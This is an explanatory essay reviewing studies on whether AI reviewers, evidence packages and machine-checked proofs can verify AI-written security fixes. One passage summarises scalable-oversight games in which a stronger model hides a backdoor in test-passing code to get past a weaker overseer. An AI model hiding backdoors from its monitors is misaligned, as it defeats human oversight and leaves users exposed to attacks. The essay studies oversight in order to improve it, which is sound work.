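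In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used AI judges alongside tests. They built 353 programs with planted vulnerabilities and had AI agents repair them. For one fix per program, the model GPT-5.6-Luna gave two separate scores from 0 to 100, using the test results and a reference fix. If the scores differed by more than 20 points, a security expert decided.

The scores differed by that much for 41 of the 353 fixes, and the expert judged 29 of those (about 71%) incomplete. But 253 of all 353 fixes (72%) had already failed the tests, so disagreement between the judgments was no better than chance at picking out bad fixes in general. It was more useful for the 100 fixes that had passed every test, because the expert found eight of those incomplete. The true number is probably higher, since the expert saw only the disagreements and would have missed any incomplete fix that both judgments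 scored highly.

Two judgments from the same model are also likely to contain the same mistakes. Luo and colleagues had also used this model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to plant the vulnerabilities and write the reference fixes, so an attack that a reference fix did not account for could easily be missing from both judgments.

A third experiment gave the judge still more help. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied 115 AI-written fixes at Google for 48 bugs, many of them memory errors or faults in which two parts of a program use the same data at once. Every fix had passed the test that exposed the bug. For each bug, a model read the developers' fix and drafted a list of what a valid fix must do. Two developers then corrected the draft, and 44 of the 50 drafts needed changes.

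With these lists, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the fixes that human raters considered valid, but 35% of the fixes it accepted were invalid. On the easier cases, where all three raters had agreed from the start, that share was 20%. Shared lists also helped human reviewers. When three of the researchers wrote their own lists for a smaller set of fixes, their verdicts often conflicted, partly because they disagreed about the root cause. New raters using agreed lists were much more consistent.

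An expert can therefore list what a fix must do and leave a model to check any number of fixes against that list. This saves a lot of work when a company compares 20 fixes for one bug, as it might when testing an AI patcher. It saves much less for a maintainer who receives one fix for a new flaw, because someone still has to work out the root cause. The developers at Google could also see the correct fix when they edited the lists.

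In each of these experiments the judge had information that a real reviewer lacks, so the PatchEval and SecProbe figures are probably optimistic. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. It reports strong results for a model that could read both the correct fix and the tests written for it, but notes that the method is hard to apply where no such tests exist. PatchEval's figures are also optimistic because most of its bad fixes failed the PoC, and a maintainer who replayed the PoC first would not have needed a judge to reject them.

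### Judging without a correct fix

A reviewer's verdict matters most when a fix has already passed the available tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three models on 90 such fixes in November 2026. AI agents had written the fixes for ordinary bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. Stricter tests and a check of every label against written rules showed that 55 of the fixes were wrong and 35 were correct.

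The reviewers were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, from largest to smallest. Each could read the whole program and run tests it wrote, but could not see the official fix or search the internet. The researchers also varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong fixes accepted | Correct fixes rejected | Cost per review |
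|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong fixes. With the same error rates on the earlier mixture of 60 complete and 40 incomplete fixes, it would accept about 57 complete and 18 incomplete ones, so almost one in four accepted fixes would be incomplete. Shen, Zhang and Wang calculate that if only one fix in six is wrong, as their data suggest for Django, review by Opus at high effort reduces the share of wrong fixes from 16.7% of all fixes to 8.8% of accepted ones.

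The 45% may overstate the reviewers' weakness, because the stricter tests came from the official fixes and some checked behaviour that the bug report did not require. By one model's assessment, the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 wrong fixes and did not require it for 32. The reviewers wrongly accepted fewer fixes where the report was clear. An unclear report is less of an excuse when reviewing a security fix, since the fix should stop an attack whether or not the report mentions it. But the reviewer still has to think of the attack, which the study did not test.

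Opus seemed to have memorised many of the official Django fixes in training. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced about two thirds of the changed lines that the reports did not already contain. This memory did not obviously improve its reviews. Opus accepted 71% of the wrong fixes in reviews that drew on it, compared with 46% in its other reviews. The reviews that used memory may simply have involved harder fixes, but a model that partly remembers the official fix could also mistake a wrong fix for it. For a newly discovered flaw, there would be no official fix to remember.

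### Reviewers weaker than the writer

The Django fixes came from many agents, so the study does not show how a reviewer's errors change as the patcher becomes stronger. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this. Two models attempted 116 programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4% and GPT-5.5 solved 71.6%. Each model then reviewed both sets of programs. It could return a program unchanged or rewrite it, but it could not run any code.

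When Claude, the stronger model, reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, the share that worked rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 repaired three of the ten wrong programs but broke 13 of the 106 correct ones.

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it repaired 21 of 33 wrong ones and broke six of 83 correct ones, which raised its success rate to 84.5%. Claude had far fewer wrong programs, so at the same rates GPT-5.5 would have repaired about six of them and broken about eight correct ones. Its review would therefore have done slightly more harm than good, even if Claude's mistakes had been as easy to spot as its own.

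A maintainer can avoid much of this harm by not letting the reviewer change the code, so that a false rejection causes only delay. Testing the reviewer's version would also have caught many of the programs it broke. The result still suggests that a weaker reviewer can stop being useful as the patcher improves. It applies only loosely to security fixes, because a contest problem states exactly what the program must do and gives the reviewer no large codebase to search.

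*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a weaker reviewer can compensate by being a different model from the writer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, were no better than reviews by Opus in a new session. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4, a much stronger outside model, together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus.

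The combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. The study gives little support to the idea that a weak reviewer is useful merely because it's different. It is also small, and Song could not verify all the records for the original model's reviews. Only a third of the planted errors were in code, and planted errors may be easier to find than gaps a patcher left by accident.

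An older paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), is the most general attempt to measure the effect of a capability gap. It had models of different strengths play four games in which one player tries to get past an overseer. It used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in 11. It then calculated how often weaker models could successfully oversee a model 400 points stronger, allowing for a chain of overseers in which each checks a slightly stronger model. The calculated success rate was 51.7% for a debate in front of a judge and 10.0% for a game about code.

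In the code game, the stronger model hides a backdoor in a program. The program must still pass its tests but give a wrong answer on one input the model chose. The weaker model reads the program and decides whether it looks suspicious. The backdoored program resembles an incomplete security fix, which also passes its tests and fails on an input the reviewer hasn't seen.

The 10% figure is not a forecast for security fixes. In the games that Engels and colleagues ran, even the strongest attackers won only about half the time against the weakest reviewers, so the figure depends heavily on the lines fitted to the results. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but they were no better at hiding the ones that did. That is encouraging for weak reviewers, but the backdoors were simple, confined to one file and often obvious to people. A gap that a patcher leaves by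 accident may be much harder to see than a planted backdoor, even though the patcher isn't trying to hide it. The security reviewer does have some advantages, because the vulnerability report gives the flaw's class and rough location.

In the debate game, judges became more accurate as their general ability rose, while the debaters' ability to mislead them stayed about the same. In the code game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer. The effect of a capability gap therefore depends on the task, and a good result for debates about general knowledge is weak evidence that weaker models can review code.

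### Shared training, extra computation and tools

The risk of shared blind spots applies to AI reviewers as well as AI attackers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this risk is greatest when the writer and reviewer come from the same model family and have no external specification of what the code should do. A weaker model from the same family might therefore be the worst reviewer, since it could share the patcher's blind spots and have more of its own.

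The evidence for this is mixed. Song found that the errors caught by two sessions of the original model overlapped more than those caught by the original model and an outsider, but only moderately. GPT-5.5 also repaired nearly two thirds of its own wrong programs, which would be impossible if a model always missed the same things when reviewing as when writing. Shared training is a good reason to prefer a reviewer from another company if it is as capable as the alternative, but not if it is much weaker.

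One argument for weaker reviewers is that they are cheap, so a maintainer can let one work longer than the patcher did. The Django results give this some support. Haiku at high effort accepted 51% of wrong fixes, compared with 67% for Opus at low effort, and cost less than a fifth as much, but it also rejected more correct fixes.

OpenAI has similar evidence from its own code reviewer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found that the reviewer caught a large share of known serious problems using a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. Their explanation is that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only a few well-chosen checks.

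This applies to rejecting a bad fix, but not to confirming a complete one. The test included only problems that an earlier model had found and people had confirmed, so it could not count the problems that every reviewer missed. The reviewer's performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code when the researchers cut its budget. The writer and the reviewer were the same underlying model, so the result doesn't show whether a weaker model could review the code.

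Extra computation also brings diminishing returns, because it helps a reviewer follow up ideas it already has but doesn't supply missing knowledge. Opus accepted 47% of the wrong Django fixes at medium effort and 45% at high effort. When Shen, Zhang and Wang had it review 20 of the fixes a second time, it gave the same verdict on all 20. A larger sample might have shown some changes, but a maintainer who asks the same model five times is unlikely to get five independent opinions.

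Tools can matter more than model strength for catching some mistakes. Even a weak model would have caught the missing import in the Grafana fix if it could compile the code, while two much more capable models might miss it by reading. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could explore the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Access to the codebase is especially important for checking whether a fix is complete, because a missed variant is often in code that the patcher did not change.

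But the three Django reviewers also had these tools and still accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong fixes. No study here varies both tools and model strength on the same security fixes, so it's unclear to what extent better tools could make up for a large gap in ability.

Changing a reviewer's instructions may reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code, and that asking them to explain their verdict and propose a repair made them reject more of it but accept less incorrect code. The paper therefore suggests running the original code and the proposed repair on extra tests to see whether the objection holds. This helps a maintainer who can't follow the reviewer's reasoning, but it works only when the model objects to something. The reasoning itself isn't a safe guide because a persuasive explanation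 can mislead a human or AI reviewer, whether it comes from the patcher or another reviewer.

For security fixes, a maintainer will usually prefer a reviewer that raises too many objections to one that raises too few, at least while there is time to investigate them. Trębacz and colleagues instead let OpenAI's everyday code reviewer miss some problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that interrupts them too often. They also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. A reviewer tuned this way can detect a possible problem but leave it out of the review because its confidence is too low.

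## Fixes that arrive with evidence or proof

A project could refuse to review a fix until the patcher has shown why it works, just as GitHub already turns away vulnerability reports that lack a working PoC. A reviewer could then know much less than the patcher, as long as checking the evidence or proof takes less expertise than producing it.

### Evidence packages

The least a project could ask for is a package of evidence. For the file server, this might include a statement of the root cause (the server opens files without checking where they are), new tests for the project to keep, and a record of requests sent before and after the fix:

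| Request | Old server | Fixed server |
|---|---|---|
| `../../passwords.txt` | Sends the passwords | Error |
| `....//....//passwords.txt` | Error | Error |
| `/etc/passwd` | Sends the file | Error |
| `manuals/../readme.txt` | Sends the file | Sends the file |

The maintainer can repeat all four requests in a few minutes without knowing why anyone would type "....//". The ten-line fix would fail the last three rows. But a patcher who thought that fix was enough would probably have sent a table with only the first row.

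Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviRepair*, describe a system in which AI agents assemble the evidence before any of them writes a fix. A coordinating agent reads the vulnerability report and forms hypotheses about the flaw. Three more agents then investigate without seeing each other's findings:

- One traces whether an attacker's input can reach the dangerous operation.
- One writes a PoC, with a check that can tell a successful attack from a blocked one.
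- One works out which inputs the fix must block and which it must leave alone.

Another agent reviews their findings and can rerun the PoC. Its instructions forbid it to treat agreement among the agents as evidence or confirm a claim that only the original report supports.

The system turns the accepted findings into a validation matrix, which is a longer version of the table above. Each row gives a case and its expected outcome. Claims that the agents couldn't confirm stay in the matrix, marked as unverified. A patching agent then writes the fix and tests it against every row. The final reviewer sees the findings, the completed matrix and the changed code, but not the patcher's reasoning, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't sway it. The reviewer can reject a fix that passes every row, because the system built the matrix and it may contain mistakes.

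Shi and colleagues compared EviRepair with two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode, running each on the same three AI models. On PatchEval, where the systems received only a description of the flaw, EviRepair's fixes passed the hidden tests for 79.1% of vulnerabilities on average, compared with 71.9% for OpenCode and 70.0% for Codex. On SEC-bench, which also supplies crash reports, the averages were 93.1%, 83.3% and 62.6%. (The abstract gives "average improvements" of 16.37% and 40.33%, but these are the gaps to the two competitors added together. The true averages are half as large.)

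On PatchEval, EviRepair beat the better competitor by 8.3 percentage points with the smallest model but by only 1.3 with the strongest. The strongest model was probably gathering much of the same evidence unprompted. The gains were largest on authorisation flaws, which let people do things they have no right to do. EviRepair had no advantage on forged server requests. The test environment had no network, so the agents could not see whether such an attack worked.

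These scores measure the whole system rather than its reviewer. With one model, letting a single agent both write and review the fix lowered the PatchEval score from 73.0% to 67.8%, but the researchers did not separately test the effect of hiding the patcher's reasoning. A maintainer relying on the reviewer would most want to know how many of the failed fixes it had approved, and the researchers don't report this.

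### Who checks the list of variants?

The final reviewer in EviRepair looks for missing rows. Its instructions list common gaps, such as a second entry point to the same operation, or a check that runs before the program has finished decoding a path. But the reviewer is also instructed to prefer checking the existing commitments "over inventing a new threat model". All the agents in a run also used the same AI model, so they may all have overlooked the same routes. If they all miss a route, the matrix will not contain it, and the reviewer will see only passes.

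Experts also miss routes. In June 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif published an attack on HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. Fourteen years earlier, the same researcher had helped break the way browsers compressed part of their requests. The researcher reviewed the replacement at its developers' request and missed the attack.

A project can rely less on the patcher to think of test cases by keeping its own. Someone who knows path traversal could write 50 awkward file names once, including "....//" and a neighbouring folder whose name begins with the target's, and the project could run them on every later fix. A maintainer could use the list without understanding it. The list would not include tricks its author had never seen, or routes specific to one program, such as the file server's preview command.

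### Removing a whole class of flaw

Some fixes make most of the list unnecessary. For example, the file server could keep a table of the files it shares, look up each requested name there, and open only the location recorded for it. It would never treat a stranger's text as a path, so no spelling could make it open any other file. The reviewer would only need to confirm that the server doesn't use the requested name in any other way. However, a request for "manuals/../readme.txt" that used to work would now fail because that name isn't in the table, and the maintainer would have to decide whether anyone needs it.

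The restricted evaluator in the Spring AI case also removes the dangerous ability instead of filtering what reaches it. PyYAML, a Python library that reads settings files, shows the risk of filtering. Some of its loading functions can create almost any Python object that a file names, which an attacker can use to run commands. In 2020 its developers blocked a known route, but attackers could still run code, as Wang and colleagues note in their paper on VulnRepairEval. An application can avoid the problem by calling `safe_load`, which produces only simple values such as text, numbers and lists. Files that rely on custom objects will then stop loading. A reviewer can check the change by searching the application for calls to the other loaders.

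For memory errors, developers can move a component to a memory-safe language such as Rust. Its compiler rejects code that might use freed memory, and a Rust program stops if it tries to write past the end of a list. Programmers can relax some of these checks in blocks marked `unsafe`. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) points out that memory safety is guaranteed only if neither the code nor its dependencies use such blocks. A reviewer can search for `unsafe` far more easily than they can imagine every script that might delete a list box at the wrong moment, as the guard in Chromium's PDF code required.

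Google's Android team counted 223 memory-safety bugs in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2025, as it wrote more of its new code in memory-safe languages, according to figures cited by Curtail, a software vendor.

But a rewrite is far larger than an ordinary fix, which usually changes fewer than ten lines. The developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used Claude to turn 535,000 lines of Zig, a language with manual memory management, into 780,000 lines of Rust. The work took 11 days and cost $165,000, according to Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní*. The developers kept the new code close to the old so that people could compare the two, even though this meant worse Rust style.

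A reviewer can't check 780,000 lines as they would a ten-line fix, but they can compare the new program with the old one. When Google's security team used AI to rewrite giflib, a library for GIF images, it ran both versions on the same generated inputs and looked for differences. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version kept its speed and compatibility, and that such translations still need human oversight. Lozano and Maier, of the Android team, suggest starting small by first replacing the riskiest existing code, such as code that handles input from strangers, and adding a thin layer of Rust so that the rest of the program can call it as before.

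The language guarantee also has gaps. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, describes memory errors in Rust's core and standard libraries. A program could trigger some of them without containing any `unsafe` code itself, so searching the project for that word would not have found them. Rust also does not prevent most other classes of flaw, so the ten-line fix would be just as incomplete in Rust.

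### Specification, proof and checker

The strongest evidence a maintainer can ask for is a proof that a computer can check. Suppose a patcher repairs a memory error in this C function by adding the `if`. The function stores one character in a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory with 64 slots numbered 0 to 63.

```
void store(char *buf, int pos, char value) {
    if (pos < 64)
        buf[pos] = value;
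}
```

A machine-checked proof has three parts:

- The specification is an exact statement of what must be true. Here it is "for every `pos` and `value`, the function writes nowhere except slots 0 to 63 of `buf`".
- The proof is a chain of logical steps from the code to that statement.
- The checker is a program that confirms each step follows from the rules of logic.

The patcher starts the proof by noting that the function writes only when `pos` is below 64, so it never writes past slot 63. The patcher must then show that `pos` is at least 0, but nothing in the code guarantees this. If `pos` is −1, the function writes just before the buffer. The iOS fix that set a maximum size but no minimum had the same flaw. Because the statement is false, the checker will not accept any proof of it. The patcher then changes the condition to `pos >= 0 && pos < 64`. Now either the condition fails and the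 function writes nothing, or it holds and `pos` is between 0 and 63. Those two cases cover all 1.1 trillion combinations of `pos` and `value`.

The reviewer reads one sentence and runs the checker. They don't have to think of −1, follow the proof or trust the patcher. The proof is a certificate that the fix is safe on every input, which no set of tests can provide for inputs of realistic size.

Mathematicians already accept proofs that a machine has checked. In November 2026 an Anthropic researcher proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, in about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, which is more than any person could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, does the checking. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that an error in one is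 unlikely to appear in the others. A simple program can therefore check the work of a far more capable AI system.

### Proofs of real repairs

*ESBMC* (2026) describes a repair system that applies this idea to C programs. A formal checker finds an error and gives a language model an example that triggers it. The model writes a fix, and the checker examines the changed program before the system accepts the fix. The system repaired up to 80% of buffer overflows and pointer errors, but only about 41% of flaws where parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. The checker also follows a program only up to a set limit, so an accepted fix can still leave an error that appears after more repetitions of a loop.

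A fix can also be safe because it does too little. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes guarding against this by comparing the complexity of the program's branching before and after the fix. That would catch a fix that deleted half the program, but not a subtler mistake. For example, with the condition `pos == 0`, the `store` function has the same branches as before and never writes outside its buffer, but 63 of its 64 slots no longer work.

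Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a far larger effort with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests, each aimed at one entry point of a program, into specifications for 239 entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that on any input under 64 MB, the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

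РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report, mentions a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with almost 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which a fuzzer would be very unlikely to reach. There are roughly 2^512,000,000 inputs of that size. Claude repaired the errors it found and proved the changed code again. A typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines, and a separate program, Rocq, checked all the proofs.

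### How much the specification has to include

If Wentworth is right that a specification takes at least as much work as the code, proof only moves the work from the code to the specification, and a buyer who can't judge one can't judge the other. Metz similarly argues in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to define how an application should behave before an AI system can prove anything about it, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't have this problem, because mathematicians agreed on its statement without having a proof.

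The specification for a security fix can be far smaller than a full description of the program. For example, you can specify that a function never writes outside its buffer without describing what the function is for. The same specification, with a different function name and buffer size, works for thousands of other functions.

The fix must also keep intended behaviour, so a full description of that behaviour seems necessary again. Theorem's *lf-lean* offers a way to avoid writing one by hand. When a change should preserve what a program does, a tool can derive the specification from the existing code. For `store`, it would be "whenever the old function stayed inside the buffer, the new one leaves memory in the same state". The version with `pos == 0` would fail this specification immediately. The method works less well when a correct fix also has to change harmless behaviour, as in one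 of the OpenSC functions, because the derived specification would reject that fix.

Wentworth's objection is therefore strong against proving that a program does everything its users want, but much weaker against proving that a fix removed one memory error.

Proofs have also become much faster and cheaper to produce. CompCert, an early verified compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof code, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, a job that had previously taken three specialists five months. Proofs still need upkeep. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes correct, unchanged code whose proof stopped working with a newer version of the prover. Ochem had an AI agent repair it, and he says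 that small changes to code can also break proofs in ways that are slow to trace. A missing proof is therefore weak evidence against a fix, and a maintainer who insists on one will sometimes reject good fixes.

### Proving the wrong statement

If the plexus-utils developers had attached a proof to their 2016 fix, they might well have specified that "the library writes a file only if its full path begins with the path of the target folder". The fix does that, so a checker would have accepted the proof, but extracting an archive could still have written files into target_EVIL. The reviewer would have needed to notice the missing slash in the specification instead of in the code, which is somewhat easier because the specification is one sentence long. Requiring that "the target folder contains the file" would have been better, because the proof would have failed and exposed the gap.

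Memory errors suffer least from this problem, because the rule is nearly the same for every program. Experts can state it once, and a maintainer who has never heard of use-after-free can rely on their wording. Someone still has to judge whether a proof's assumptions hold. The proof about `store` assumes that `buf` has 64 slots. If another part of the program passes `store` a buffer with 32 slots, the proof remains valid but the attack works. The proofs for the 123 libraries assume a program that does one thing at a time, on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, and most phones and servers use other processors.

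Authorisation flaws have no common rule. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, define a successful repair by two conditions, which in words are roughly:

```
closure:       the fixed program denies every request that exploits the flaw
preservation:  the fixed program still allows every request that the old
               program allowed and the intended policy allows
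```

Even these two conditions are easy to get wrong. Without the words "and the intended policy allows", the second would require a fix to preserve the attack too, and no fix could meet both. It is harder to find out what the intended policy is. Liu and colleagues say that developers rarely write it down and that the source code is often its only real specification, but a vulnerable program's source code departs from the intended policy.

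Researchers had AI models and agents try to repair 46 access-control flaws in six web applications. Of the 2,735 fixes that could be applied and built, 23.4% got the content of the access rule wrong, while 6.0% put the check in the wrong place. One flaw in XWiki, software for running wikis, let users with disabled accounts switch them back on. An AI-written fix refused any account whose `disabled` property was 1, but XWiki has no such property. It marks a disabled account by setting `active` to 0. A patcher could correctly prove that the fixed program never reactivates an account whose `disabled` property is 1, but this wouldn't show that the flaw was fixed. To notice the problem, a reviewer would need to know how XWiki records disabled accounts, which the patcher also needed to know to write a correct fix.

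AI systems now write specifications as well as proofs. When Google DeepMind verified the library behind Signal, its agents drafted the specifications, wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. If that means 1% of the Lean code, people had about 65,000 lines to review. Inc. Russia quotes the heads of Proofcraft, a verification company, warning that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security.

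An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a model finds many more bugs when it is told the right rule. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, meaning places where a program breaks a rule it should follow. By attempting informal proofs that the code was correct, the model found all 21 when it was told the rule, but only eight when it had to work out the rule from the code. It may have remembered some of the bugs from training, but that would have helped it in both trials.

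A maintainer may know the rules a program should enforce better than any AI system. Even without security training, they can state that team leaders may open only their own team's salary files, and a stronger AI system can then prove that a fix enforces this rule. But the proof will still succeed if the maintainer forgets to say what should happen when an employee changes teams.
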